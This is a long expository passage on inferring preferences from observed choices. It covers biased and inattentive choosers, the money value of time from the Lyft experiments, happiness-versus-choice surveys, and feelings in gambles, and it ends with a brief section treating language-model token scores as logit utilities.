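Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit may be making a mistake each time, or she may like smoking more than she admits. An analyst who assumes only that people usually get easy choices right cannot tell which is true, and needs a more detailed model of how people make mistakes.

### Modelling false beliefs and temptation

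In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In their model, the person may be wrong about the world and may discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the utility of an outcome *d* periods away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1 and days as periods, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

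A naive chooser doesn't foresee such reversals, while a sophisticated one plans around them. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A standard model would treat at least one of these journeys as a random error. The new model covers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and randomness, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how plausible each is given the route.

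Often several explanations survive. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known. Evans and colleagues therefore compared the model's explanations with those of human judges:

- 120 people rated explanations of the two journeys, knowing that the traveller had accurate beliefs and had gone to the café before. They rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.
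- 71 others wrote their own explanations without that background. False beliefs and simple preferences were now more common explanations than temptation, and the model ranked them above temptation too.
- 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the judges agreed.

The last result is weak evidence because an even split falls within the reported 7-point margin of error. Still, it suggests that people don't simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one. A more basic limitation is that the travellers were fictional, so the experiments show that the model reasons somewhat like people but cannot show that either is right. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

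### Modelling limited attention

People also choose badly because finding out more takes effort. In models of rational inattention, the chooser first decides how closely to look, weighing better decisions against the effort of attention, and then picks what seems best. Suppose a traveller has to work out which of two routes is delayed. Getting it right is worth €1 on an ordinary day and €10 on a day when she has a flight to catch. If she is right 90% of the time on ordinary days and 60% on flight days, her expected gain over one day of each kind is €0.90 + €6.00 = €6.90. If she swapped the two levels of attention, she would expect €0.60 + €9.00 = €9.60 for the same total effort. So if a euro matters equally to her on both days, her behaviour doesn't fit the model, whatever effort each level of attention takes.

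Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean turned this idea into a general test in 2015. A person passes if reallocating attention between problems would not raise the total gain. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) proved that the test is a special case of GARP. Levels of attention replace baskets of goods, and a more informative level counts as a larger basket. The observer knows the utilities and looks for the cost of attention, whereas in Afriat's problem the observer knows the budget and looks for the utility function. Caplin and Dean's condition corresponds to Afriat's inequalities with all the multipliers equal. If the multipliers can differ, so that a euro may matter more on ordinary days than on flight days, the traveller passes after all.

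In 2020, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak applied rational inattention to YouTube comments. According to Rawat and Rust, their method tests whether the observed choices fit a reward function combined with a cost of attention, and recovers both. The method can therefore distinguish someone who doesn't care about a difference between options from someone who finds it too much trouble to notice. But a flexible cost of attention can account for many kinds of error, so choices that pass the test may still come from habit or imitation.

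### What a wrong model of the chooser does to the reward

Misjudging the amount of randomness does little harm if the rewards assumed to be known are zero, because it only rescales the rewards, as it does logit weights. A wrong discount factor is more serious, as the studying example showed, and so is a wrong assumption about beliefs.

Suppose the council has always turned away half of new traders, but the traders don't know this and expect a stall as soon as they pay. They still start 42% of the time. An analyst who knows the true refusal rate and assumes the traders know it too will infer a starting cost of about €2,700 instead of €5,000. The model fits perfectly, but the analyst has mistaken the effect of the traders' false belief for the effect of a low starting cost. If the council then publishes the refusal rate, the analyst will predict no change, although the share of people who start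 should fall to 19%.

Treating a systematic bias as random error can reverse the inferred preference. If someone who prefers the café gives in to doughnuts on two visits out of three, a logit model assigns the doughnut shop a utility ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the café's. More visits in the same proportion would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

Sometimes the reward is obvious and the analyst can work out the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and others, which assumes that a server wants only to win the game. Servers did not make the best choices of where to aim, and the study attributes this to mistaken beliefs about how a serve's direction affects the chance of winning.

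## What choices show about money and time

Economists call the exchange rate between money and time the value of time, and usually give it in dollars per hour. Governments need this number because saved time is usually the largest benefit of new infrastructure, according to *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020).

### Why an hour might be worth an hour's pay

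Suppose a theatre ticket costs €30 and the evening takes three hours. For someone who could have earned €20 an hour after tax in that time, the play costs €90, because she also gives up €60 in earnings. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, applied this reasoning to everything people do outside work. He described the household as a small factory that combines goods and time to produce what people actually want, such as a meal, a night's sleep or a play.

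She seems to face two limits, one on money and one on hours. But she can turn hours into money by working longer, so Becker combined them into one:

spending on goods + (wage × hours not worked) = other income + (wage × all hours)

Every hour outside work is therefore worth her wage, so she should pay up to €20 to save an hour on the way home. When wages rise, people should shift from activities that take a lot of time to those that take a lot of money. Becker thought this helped explain why people with higher incomes do not have many more children, since raising a child takes so many hours.

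The equality holds only if she can choose how long she works. If her contract fixes 40 hours a week, she can't sell the hour she saves. That hour might be worth €8 to her if she would have liked more work, or €30 if she is already exhausted. Becker acknowledged in a footnote that employers partly control working time in the short run, though people can eventually change jobs. He also allowed for the cost of an hour often being lower at weekends, when many firms are closed. As an example, he cited a shipping line whose advertisements said that businessmen would save time because every Atlantic crossing included a weekend.

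The value of her time also depends on how pleasant the hours are. Suppose she earns €20 an hour and can choose her hours, but dislikes her job, so that €5 of each hour's pay compensates her for the unpleasantness. She will keep working until an hour at home is worth €15 to her. If an hour of reading on a quiet bus is worth €6, avoiding that hour is worth €9. If the bus is so crowded that an hour on it is as bad as losing €6, avoiding it is worth €21. A value of time estimated from one kind of journey may therefore be wrong for another, even when her wage is the same.

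### What Lyft riders paid to avoid waiting

In ordinary data on taxis, fares and waits tend to rise together when demand is high, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Goldszmidt and colleagues, three of whom worked for the ride-hailing company Lyft, separated the effects by experiment. For eight weeks in the winter of 2015–16, Lyft randomly assigned about 720,000 customers in nine American cities to different waits and prices. It passed over the nearest drivers to lengthen waits by about 1.6 minutes on average. It also changed the surcharge for busy periods, raising the average fare by 2.5% or lowering it by 2%. A second experiment changed only the waits, adding at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds. Together, the two experiments covered 13 cities, 3.7 million customers and 14.8 million openings of the app.

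Lyft could not see its customers' alternatives, such as walking or taking a train. To deal with this, the analysis assumes that people don't care how long they would have waited for a ride they don't take. A longer wait then affects them only by making the ride less attractive, as a higher fare does, so one can look for the fare increase that would put off as many riders as an extra minute of waiting.

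A 1% longer wait reduced requests by about 0.043%, and a 1% higher price reduced them by about 0.59%. The longer wait had the same effect as a price rise of 0.043/0.59, or 0.073%. UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money* gives the average wait as 3.08 minutes and the average price as $13.83, so 1% of the wait is 1.85 seconds and 0.073% of the price is about one cent. Riders therefore valued their waiting time at a little under $20 an hour. The paper's own estimate is $19.38 in 2015 dollars, with a standard error of $1.39.

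The estimated value of time was about 75% of the mean after-tax wage, or roughly equal to the median. Regions with higher wages had higher values of time (rank correlation 0.73), which is consistent with Becker's theory. The value was 50% higher in rush hour than at off-peak times, 20% higher in city centres than in suburbs and 10% higher on weekdays than at weekends. People also valued each minute more when the wait was long, so the average may understate the harm of long delays.

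The estimate comes from a large randomised experiment with real fares, but applying it to other travel requires assuming that people would pay as much to shorten a ride as to shorten a wait. Goldszmidt and colleagues make this assumption and say that no experiment has yet tested it. Someone waiting for a Lyft can finish an email, which is harder while driving in a traffic jam. Most riders in the first experiment saw only a percentage surcharge, without an estimate of the fare. If people resent surcharges more than ordinary fares, these riders would have reacted too strongly to price, and the estimated value of their time would be too low.

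Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, studied a platform in Prague where drivers bid for each trip and the customer picks from their offers. Someone who turns down a €7 ride in ten minutes for an €8 ride in four values her time at €10 an hour or more. The analyst sees the menu of rides, but the market set the prices and waits, so the estimates depend more on the statistical model than the Lyft ones do. An earlier version, *The Value of Time*, found that demand was about four times as sensitive to price as to waiting. The ratio for Lyft was nearly 14, but this alone does not show that people in Prague value their time more, because the value also depends on the fare and the wait. With a ratio of four, an €8 ride after an eight-minute wait implies €15 an hour, and the same ride after a four-minute wait implies €30. The earlier version also put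 the value of time 16% lower outside working hours, a smaller difference than Lyft found between rush hour and the rest of the day.

American transport planners have used lower figures. In 1997 the Department of Transportation adopted a rule that values personal travel at half of a typical household's hourly income, or about $14 according to WOSU (2020). Goldszmidt and colleagues give a range of 33% to 50% of the wage across federal agencies, or at most $14.20 an hour in 2015. Agencies apply the lower end to recreation, where people may enjoy the journey, and the full wage to driving for work. The difference can decide whether a project goes ahead. Saving a million hours a year is worth $14.2 million at the official rate and $19.4 million at the Lyft estimate, so a road that costs $17 million a year would be worth building only at the Lyft estimate.

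### When a high value of time means that money matters little

Goldszmidt and colleagues recommend using different values of time for different cities where possible. A planner who did so would spend more to save an hour in a rich city than in a poor one, but the estimates don't show that time matters more to the rich. Suppose Anna pays up to $60 to save an hour and Ben pays up to $15. Anna may care four times as much about time, or Ben may care four times as much about money. Fitting a logit model to each of them would not show which is true, because the size of the fitted weights also depends on how predictably each person chooses.

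In Kibera, a slum near Nairobi, working women spend a median of 42 hours a week on paid work and 36 on unpaid work, as Whillans and West (2022) report in *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*. Paying someone to wash a load of laundry costs about 500 shillings, more than three times the average daily wage, and 76.5% of the women in a pilot survey said they never did so. An analyst who expressed these women's value of time in dollars would get a very low number. It would be low because they have so little money that giving up 500 shillings would hurt more than doing the washing, not because they have time to spare.

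An older person with good savings and few years left can spend freely with little risk of running out. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, gives this as one reason why the marginal utility of income, the benefit of one more dollar, is probably lower for older people than for younger people with the same income. Such a person might therefore pay more than a younger one for the same taxi ride, even if she valued the time it saved no more highly.

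Hammitt's main argument is that choices cannot reveal the marginal utility of income without strong assumptions, even for one person. Relabelling utilities leaves every exchange rate unchanged but changes how much utility a dollar adds. For example, someone who always prefers more money to less could have a utility equal to her income, its logarithm or its square. A dollar at an income of $20,000 adds as much utility as a dollar at $200,000 under the first function, ten times as much under the second and a tenth as much under the third. All three functions predict the same choices between guaranteed sums of money.

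Economists have several ways of choosing among such functions, and Hammitt finds an extra assumption in each:

- They can assume that some good is worth the same to everyone. If an hour is equally valuable to Anna and Ben, a dollar must matter four times as much to Ben. A planner who accepts this is in effect counting benefits in hours instead of dollars.
- They can ask people how happy they are at different incomes. This assumes that moving from 6 to 7 on the scale is the same improvement as moving from 3 to 4, and that it means the same for everyone.
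- They can use choices between lotteries. Someone who prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing may get less from the second $50 than from the first, or she may simply dislike risk.
- They can study income taxes, on the assumption that governments set them to maximise social welfare. The result then mixes what a dollar does for each person with how much the government cares about that person.

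The case for measuring wellbeing from choices is strongest for choices between lotteries. Matthew Adler and John Broome argue that a utility function fitted to these choices measures wellbeing if we accept that people are neutral towards risks to their wellbeing itself. The interval scale that lotteries provide would then be a scale of benefit. But we cannot confirm this assumption from choices between lotteries, because a person who was not neutral towards such risks could make exactly the same choices.

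Comparing two people's utilities requires another decision. Suppose Cara's utility rises with the square root of her income and Dan's rises in a straight line with his. One convention gives everyone a utility of 0 with no income and 1 with €100,000. At €64,000, Cara then has 0.80 and Dan 0.64, so she is better off. Another convention assumes that they are equally well off at a poverty line of €16,000, and that an extra euro there is worth the same to both. If we measure Dan's utility as his income in thousands of euros, then at €64,000 he has 64 and Cara has only 48. We cannot use either person's choices to decide between the two conventions. Hammitt concludes that weights for comparing people have to come from judgement, and that evidence about happiness, health and income can inform these weights but cannot confirm them.

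### Two habits that conflict

Exchange rates between money and time are easier to compare within one person's life. Suppose someone drives 30 minutes every week to save $5 on groceries, so an hour of her time seems to be worth at most $10 to her. She also pays $20 a week for a taxi that saves 20 minutes, so an hour seems to be worth at least $60. No single rate fits both habits. If she dropped both, she would give up the $5 saving but keep the $20 fare, and the 30 minutes she no longer spent driving for groceries would more than make up for the 20 minutes the taxi had saved. She would have $15 and 10 minutes more every week.

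A more flexible utility function can't remove the conflict. If she cares only about her total money and total free time, and wants more of both, every possible function ranks dropping both habits above keeping them. But the conflict doesn't show which habit is the mistake, because that depends on what her time is worth. Only the drive makes sense if her time is worth $5 an hour, and only the taxi does at $100 an hour. At $30 an hour, each habit leaves her $10 worse off.

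She may be allocating her time and money badly. People pick up habits at different times and for different reasons, and she may never have compared these two. Or she may be doing what psychologists call mental accounting, which means keeping money in separate budgets and judging each purchase within its own. Saving five dollars on groceries then feels like a success, and the taxi comes out of a travel budget that has room for it.

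Whillans and West mention earlier findings that time is less fungible than money and that people find it harder to keep track of the time they gain. Half an hour saved on Saturday can't be used on Monday morning. If an hour is worth $8 to her on Saturday and $70 on Monday, both habits are sensible. Dropping them would gain her 10 minutes overall, but she would lose time on Monday, when she values it more. The Lyft results suggest that timing alone seldom explains such a large gap, since the value of time was only 50% higher in rush hour and the two habits imply at least a sixfold difference. But the 50% is an average over many riders, and one person's value of time could vary much more if she has a meeting she cannot miss.

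The record may also leave out a feature, such as comfort. If an hour is worth $30 to her, both habits make sense as long as she gets at least $10 of enjoyment from the drive and $10 of comfort from the taxi. Perhaps she listens to music on the way to the shop and hates the bus.

An observer could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the shopper keeps making the trip after the discount ends, she probably likes it. If she would not drive 30 minutes to collect $5 in cash, it matters to her that the money comes off a grocery bill. If she gives up both habits as soon as someone shows her the calculation, she had probably never done it. Until then, the calculation gives the observer good reason to ask about her habits, but not to tell her to drop them.

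### Are people who put time first happier?

In *People Who Choose Time Over Money Are Happier*, Hershfield, Mogilner and Barnea (2016) asked 4,415 Americans whether they would rather have more time or more money. Most (64%) chose money, but those who chose time were happier, averaging 4.91 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale.

This is a stated preference with no prices attached, so it gives no exchange rate. Someone may answer "time" because she values it highly or because she already has enough money. The second reason clearly accounts for some of these answers, since people who chose time had higher incomes, worked longer hours and felt that they had more money and less time. Among travellers at a railway station, who were richer and busier than the online participants, 55% chose time.

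Hershfield and colleagues therefore controlled for income, working hours and how much time and money people felt they had. The link between choosing time and happiness remained, but it was small after they also accounted for factors such as age and marriage. In the 2017 doctoral thesis *Exchanging cents for seconds*, Whillans found a similar link in five studies of 7,196 people, with controls that included financial security and materialism. However, controls can remove only the differences that researchers measure, and happiness could itself lead people to choose time.

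Hershfield and colleagues used short writing tasks to test whether wanting time makes people happier and whether happiness makes people choose time. In the first experiment, people who wrote about why they would want more time were slightly happier afterwards than people who wrote about wanting more money (4.55 against 4.31). Neither group differed significantly from a third group that wrote down facts, and the overall difference among the three was not significant at the usual 5% level. In the other experiment, 35.5% of people who had written about being happy chose time, compared with 21.7% of those who had written about being unhappy. The evidence that happiness makes people choose time is therefore at least as good as the evidence for the reverse.

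The preference between time and money is not very stable either. When Hershfield and colleagues repeated their question after a year, one in four people gave a different answer. Whillans, however, described the preference as stable in PsyPost's *Valuing your time more than money is linked to happiness* (2016), which reports on six studies with more than 4,600 participants.

Following people over time gives better evidence. Whillans, Macchia and Dunn, in *Valuing Time Over Money Predicts Happiness After A Major Life Transition*, surveyed about 1,000 students who were about to graduate. Those who valued time over money were happier a year after graduation, even when the analysis controlled for their happiness before graduation. This makes it less likely that being happy led them to value time, but nobody assigned the students their priorities, so an unmeasured trait could still explain both.

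Experimenters can assign time and money more easily than priorities. In Vancouver, 60 working adults received 40 Canadian dollars on each of two weekends, to spend once on saving time and once on a material purchase. They were in a better mood after saving time than after buying the material item. The experiment was small, measured only immediate mood and involved fairly affluent people. Surveys of more than 4,000 people found that the link between buying time and life satisfaction did not depend on income. However, *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age, gender, or income?* points out that the researchers had not designed the surveys to test this.

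Whillans and West ran a much larger experiment in Kibera, where money is far scarcer. For three weeks, they gave some working mothers vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, others the same value in cash, and a third group nothing. The vouchers reduced the burden of unpaid work by 2.27 points out of a possible 3, compared with 0.67 for cash. But among the 1,070 women who finished the study, the three groups ended with similar levels of wellbeing, stress and conflict at home. The data on wellbeing were about 41 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did.

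All three groups had become happier and less stressed, including the women who received nothing, so without that group the researchers would have wrongly credited the vouchers with the improvement. The result is consistent with the surveys, because receiving time for three weeks is different from caring more about time than money. But it is evidence against the idea that giving people time will make them happier than giving them cash of the same value, at least where people are very poor.

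## What choices show about feelings

The women in Kibera reported how they felt after receiving vouchers, cash or nothing. Their answers cannot show how much weight they put on their feelings, because they did not choose between the vouchers and the cash. To estimate that weight, an analyst needs both choices and a rating of how each option feels. "How it feels" can mean several things.

### Expected mood, felt mood and the feeling of choosing

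A commuter who takes a taxi for the sake of her mood is acting on the mood she expects. The commuter model uses this expected mood, because commuters rated both options in advance. Each point on the rating had a weight of 0.50, equivalent to $2.50.

Researchers can measure a person's mood after a choice only for the option she took. To estimate how she would have felt after the other option, they have to compare her with similar people or let chance decide the outcome. Her mood may affect her next choice, though it comes too late to affect the one that produced it. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* gives the example of an investor who earns the same modest return from two stocks, one while the market surges and the other while it falls. The return is more disappointing during the surge, so the paper's model predicts that the investor will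 later lean towards the stock that earned it while the market fell.

Choosing can itself bring guilt, pride or anxiety. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, describe Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She splits it equally because she would feel guilty about leaving her friend with nothing. This makes her look generous, although she would be delighted if someone else gave her all the money. Letting her hand the decision to someone who is sure to favour her would not reveal this wish, because she would feel responsible for that too. Other feelings don't affect choices. If having to decide makes her equally anxious whatever she picks, the anxiety lowers the utility of every option by the same amount, and choices depend only on differences in utility between options.

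Bernheim and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment in which people chose how to divide a sum with a partner. They asked participants which feelings they expected from each division, and estimated from their choices how much weight each feeling carried. They then used these weights to compare the same division when the participant chose it and when a computer did. By this measure, participants were better off when the computer chose, especially if the division was unequal. The comparison assumes that a given amount of guilt matters equally in both situations. If that assumption is right, people's choices can be a poor guide to what they would like others to decide for them.

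### Predicting gambles from feelings

Most people turn down an even chance of winning or losing the same amount. Prospect theory represents this by giving losses more weight than equal gains. Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (*Models of Affective Decision Making*, 2016) tested whether losses also affect feelings more than equal gains do, measuring feelings and choices in separate tasks.

In the feelings task, 56 adults repeatedly picked one of two shapes. One shape, chosen at random, carried a gain or a loss of between 20p and £12, and the other carried nothing. In some rounds people rated how happy or unhappy they expected to be, and in others they rated how they felt after seeing the result. Charpentier and colleagues subtracted the rating for getting nothing and compared ten formulas linking feelings to money. The best one had the same shape for gains and losses:

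feeling = β × amount^ρ for a gain, and −β × amount^ρ for a loss

The average ρ was 0.51 for expected feelings and 0.43 for experienced ones, so winning £10 felt less than 1.5 times as good as winning £5. The average β was 0.86 for expected feelings and 0.82 for experienced ones. With these averages, people predicted their reaction to £1 almost correctly but overestimated their reaction to £10 by about 28%. Losing an amount felt about as bad as winning it felt good.

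In the other task, the same people made around 300 choices between a 50:50 gamble and a guaranteed amount. Suppose the gamble is to win £10 or lose £6, and the guaranteed amount is zero. Under the average formula, the expected feelings are 2.79 for the win and −2.14 for the loss. Halving each and adding them gives 0.32, so someone who weighs both feelings equally will usually gamble. Someone who weighs the feeling about the loss more than 1.3 times as heavily as the feeling about the win will usually decline.

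Charpentier and colleagues estimated these weights with a logit model and found that feelings about losses counted for more than feelings about gains when a gamble combined a gain with a loss. When every outcome was a gain or every outcome was a loss, the weights did not differ significantly. This may be because losses attract more attention when they compete with gains. An analyst with only the choices would have seen loss aversion and might have concluded that losses hurt more.

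The models based on feelings also fit the gambles better than five models based on money. The money models used the amounts, their logarithms, or the amounts adjusted for each person's loss aversion, attitude to risk, or both. Charpentier and colleagues estimated the adjustments from half of the choices and compared all the models on the other half. The models based on feelings fit better in 99 of 100 random splits. However, each model's final weights came from the half used for the comparison, so this was not a full test on held-out choices. The feelings in these models were also calculated from amounts of money, using a curve based on each person's ratings. The result shows that such a curve describes a person's gambles well, but not that feelings drove them.

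Another model included people's actual ratings alongside the amounts. Losses again had more weight than gains, but only in the ratings. People with a larger gap between the two weights were also more loss averse (a correlation of 0.56 for expected feelings). This is better evidence that the ratings contain something the amounts do not. It is less certain that people feel large gains and losses equally strongly, because an earlier study with imaginary stakes of $200 found that losses felt worse.

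### Happier with one option, choosing the other

Small gambles involve little besides money. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) studied a wider range of decisions. They asked people which of two options would make them happier and which they would choose. The 2,699 respondents were patients in a Denver waiting room, members of a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. One question compared a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night with one that pays $140,000 and allows about 6.

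People who answered both questions gave matching answers 83% of the time. Among students who expected one job to make them happier than the other, 23% expected to be happier with the job that allowed more sleep but would choose the one that paid more, while 1% said the reverse. In all seven questions that set money against something else, people favoured money more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

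Choice and expected happiness agreed most often for a free slice of apple or orange, where only 5% of answers conflicted. For a choice between two summer internships, 38% of answers conflicted. Benjamin and colleagues described one internship as extremely interesting but no help to the student's career, and the other as probably boring but helpful in getting a job. Nearly all the conflicting answers came from students who expected to be happier in the interesting internship but would take the boring one.

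The 83% depends on the options offered, so it is not the share of people who care only about happiness. Some respondents chose three times between a painter's posthumous fame and a better-paid career, with a different salary each time. On average, 12% gave conflicting answers at each salary, but 22% did so at least once.

To find out what else mattered, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. The table shows how far a one-point difference in each rating moved their choice, on a six-point scale from definitely choosing one option to definitely choosing the other:

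| | Own happiness left out | Own happiness included | Corrected for noisy ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own happiness | – | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Sense of purpose | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Control over life | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Family's happiness | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Social status | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Health | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choices, explaining 38% of the variation on its own. Adding the other 11 aspects raised this to 41%. For the internships, however, the other aspects raised the share explained from 24% to 37%, with purpose, family and status contributing most. In their own accounts, many students also mentioned long-term success or the happiness of family and friends. Only 7% thought that any conflict between their answers was a mistake.

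Some of the conflict may come from the survey itself, because people who are asked two similar questions may assume the answers should differ. Benjamin and colleagues checked this by giving some people only one of the questions. The gap between the share who chose an option and the share who expected to be happier with it then averaged 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when everyone answered both.

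The choices were also hypothetical. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin and the same colleagues (2014) studied real choices by surveying 561 American medical students who had just ranked hospitals for their residencies. The matching system gives students good reason to rank honestly. A hospital's prestige and how well it suited the student's partner mattered less in students' predictions of their own happiness than in their rankings, while social life mattered more. Predictions of life satisfaction came closer to the rankings but differed from them in the same ways. An analyst who used either prediction to measure utility would therefore misjudge how much of one feature students would give up for another.

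### Trading points of happiness for points of health

Most of these comparisons involve a handful of goals that the researchers chose. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) covered 126 aspects of life, from sleep to trust in the courts. They collected more than a million choices from 3,358 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The main estimates use about 574,000 choices by the 896 people who had rated all 126 aspects.

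Respondents first rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100, where the ends of the scale meant the lowest and highest levels possible. They then chose between small changes from those levels, such as 2 more points of their family's happiness or 6 more points of having their traditions honoured. Someone who takes the 2 points seems to value a point of family happiness at least three times as highly. Changes ranged from 1 to 8 points, and some questions offered two losses instead of two gains. If *M* is the value of one more point and Δ the number of points on offer, the model predicts that a person usually picks aspect *j* over aspect *k* when

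log *M*ⱼ − log *M*ₖ + log(Δⱼ/Δₖ) > 0

A random term accounts for the exceptions, as in other random utility models. The results are exchange rates between points, scaled so that an average aspect has a value of 1.

Family, financial security and health ranked highest, with values of about 5 to 20 for the leading aspects in these groups. For parents, their children's health had a value of 67. The usual survey measures of happiness and life satisfaction had values of only 1.6 to 2, and status was near the bottom. The figure of 67 is less certain than the ranking, because no question involved a trade of more than 8 points of one thing for 1 of another. A ratio that high has to be inferred from chains of comparisons and the assumed pattern of errors.

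A point of health may not be the same size as a point of happiness. But the order hardly changed when Benjamin and colleagues replaced points with standard deviations, which scale each aspect by how much people differ on it (rank correlation 0.99). For many aspects, people with lower levels value another point more, so a happy person may put a low value on extra happiness because she already has plenty.

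All of these are stated preferences, and people may exaggerate their concern for their children or deny wanting status. Benjamin and colleagues offer three replies:

- In an earlier experiment with beef steaks, people overstated how much they would pay in total when the choice was imaginary, but not how much extra they would pay for a better steak. The survey relies on comparisons of this second type.
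- Generosity and doing one's duty ranked 107th and 103rd, which is surprising if people were trying to look good. In a follow-up survey, respondents judged which wishes people would play down to avoid looking bad. These judgements explained 15% of the variation in the results, and removing their influence left the order nearly unchanged (rank correlation 0.94).
- When asked directly how much they would give up for more of each aspect, people gave answers that closely matched the estimates (correlation 0.93).

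The first reply is the most relevant to real behaviour, but its evidence concerns steaks, and choices about a child's health may be very different. The third shows that people answer consistently, but they could also do that if they were consistently mistaken about themselves. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to fully imagine some of the changes, and call for tests with real choices.

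Happiness ranked much higher in another large survey. In *Would you choose to be happy?*, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos asked people in Britain and the United States to trade happiness against income, physical health, family, career success and education. On average, people preferred happiness to all of these except health. The two rankings may not contradict each other, because exchange rates depend on the size of the units, and "family" as one item is not the same as a child's health. But because they differ, it is risky to quote either as showing where happiness ranks among people's priorities.

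### Other reasons for a low weight on mood

Suppose an analyst fits a utility function to a commuter's choices and finds that it puts almost no weight on mood. The commuter may not care about mood, but at least three other explanations are possible.

She may be bad at predicting her moods. If she chooses by expected mood but her expectations bear no relation to how she later feels, felt mood will get a weight near zero and expected mood will keep its weight of 0.50. But if she always expects a taxi to lift her mood twice as much as it does, each point of felt mood will get a weight of 1.00. The overestimates that Charpentier and colleagues found would therefore make people seem to care more about felt mood.

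Medical students seem to make forecasting errors that matter more. *Medical residency match applicants undervalue factors that predict stress and burnout* followed two graduating classes in California from shortly before they learned which hospital they would join. If students give too little weight to the causes of later stress, a model fitted to that stress will make them look indifferent to it, when they may not have foreseen it. Asking people how they decided can help to separate those who ignored a forecast from those who followed a bad one. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, students reported how much they had relied on forecasts of their happiness when ranking hospitals. But forecasting errors cannot explain why students in the 2012 and 2014 surveys departed from their own predictions of happiness, because those surveys did not use measures of how students actually felt.

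Noise in the ratings is the second explanation. Barnsley (2014), in *Subjective Wellbeing, Mean Reversion and Risk*, points out that even if reported wellbeing follows utility on average, random error can put any two situations in the wrong order. If the noise is unrelated to everything else in the model, and so is mood, then roughly

fitted weight = true weight × (variance of real differences in mood) / (variance of real differences + variance of noise)

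With equal variances, the commuter's estimated weight on mood falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and a point of mood seems to be worth $1.25 instead of $2.50. Collecting more choices with equally noisy ratings doesn't correct this error. If faster trips also improve her mood, the analyst attributes some of mood's effect to travel time, as also happens when the analysis omits mood.

To correct for noise in the ratings, the analyst can have people rate the same options twice and estimate the noise from how much the two ratings disagree. The analyst can then add more noise on purpose, measure how much the weight shrinks, and estimate what it would be with no noise. In the commuter's case, doubling the variance of the noise would lower the weight from 0.25 to 0.17, and tripling it would lower the weight to about 0.13. Following the same curve back to zero noise gives a weight of 0.50.

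Benjamin and colleagues used a version of this method in 2012, after surveying 230 of the students a second time. The weight on happiness rose from 0.46 to 0.59 (last column of the table), so noise had lowered the original estimate by more than a fifth. Purpose, control, family and status also kept their weights, so noise does not explain why they matter. The correction may be too large, because the second survey came weeks or months after the first and the method would have treated any real change of mind as noise.

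The third explanation is that mood affects choices, but its effect appears in the model's weights on other features. A commuter may mind long trips only because they spoil her mood, but the effect may appear in the weight on travel time. To separate the two, the analyst needs trips where mood and travel time don't move together, such as rides on a slow bus with comfortable seats.

The students' answers show this overlap. When own happiness was included, the weight on purpose fell from 0.21 to 0.12 and the weight on health fell from 0.07 to zero. Health may therefore have mattered in these decisions mainly because students expected it to make them happier. Leaving out the other 11 aspects raised the weight on happiness only from 0.46 to 0.54. The overlap could matter more in the 2025 survey, which asked people to value a point of happiness with everything else held fixed. If a mother wants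 her child to be healthy partly for her own peace of mind, that part of her concern may count towards the child's health rather than her own happiness.

Feelings can also change the weights on other features without having a weight of their own. *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes* (Suter, Pachur and colleagues, 2015) compared gambles for money with more emotional decisions about medical treatment, and found that people responded much less to differences in probability when the outcomes were emotional. *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making* measured people's feelings during a series of gambles. When they felt more aroused, they were more averse to losses and risk and chose more consistently, but how pleasant they felt had no reliable effect. To detect such effects, an analyst has to let the weights on money and risk vary with how the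 person feels at the time, because adding mood as one more feature with a fixed weight will miss them.

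## Recovering the preferences of language models

An analyst has to guess a commuter's utilities from her choices. With some language models, the analyst can read off numbers that play the same part. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It calculates a score *u* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws the next token at random, with

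probability of token *i* = *e*^(*u*ᵢ/τ) / (sum of *e*^(*u*ⱼ/τ) over all tokens)

where τ, the temperature, is a setting that controls how random the draw is. If the model has to answer "A" or "B", this is the logit formula with scores in place of utilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, therefore treat the scores as utilities. The random term, which stands for everything the analyst doesn't know about a commuter, is here just the draw made by the software. For open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public, they read the scores directly. For the others, such as GPT-4o, they asked each question many times and fitted a logit model to the answers.

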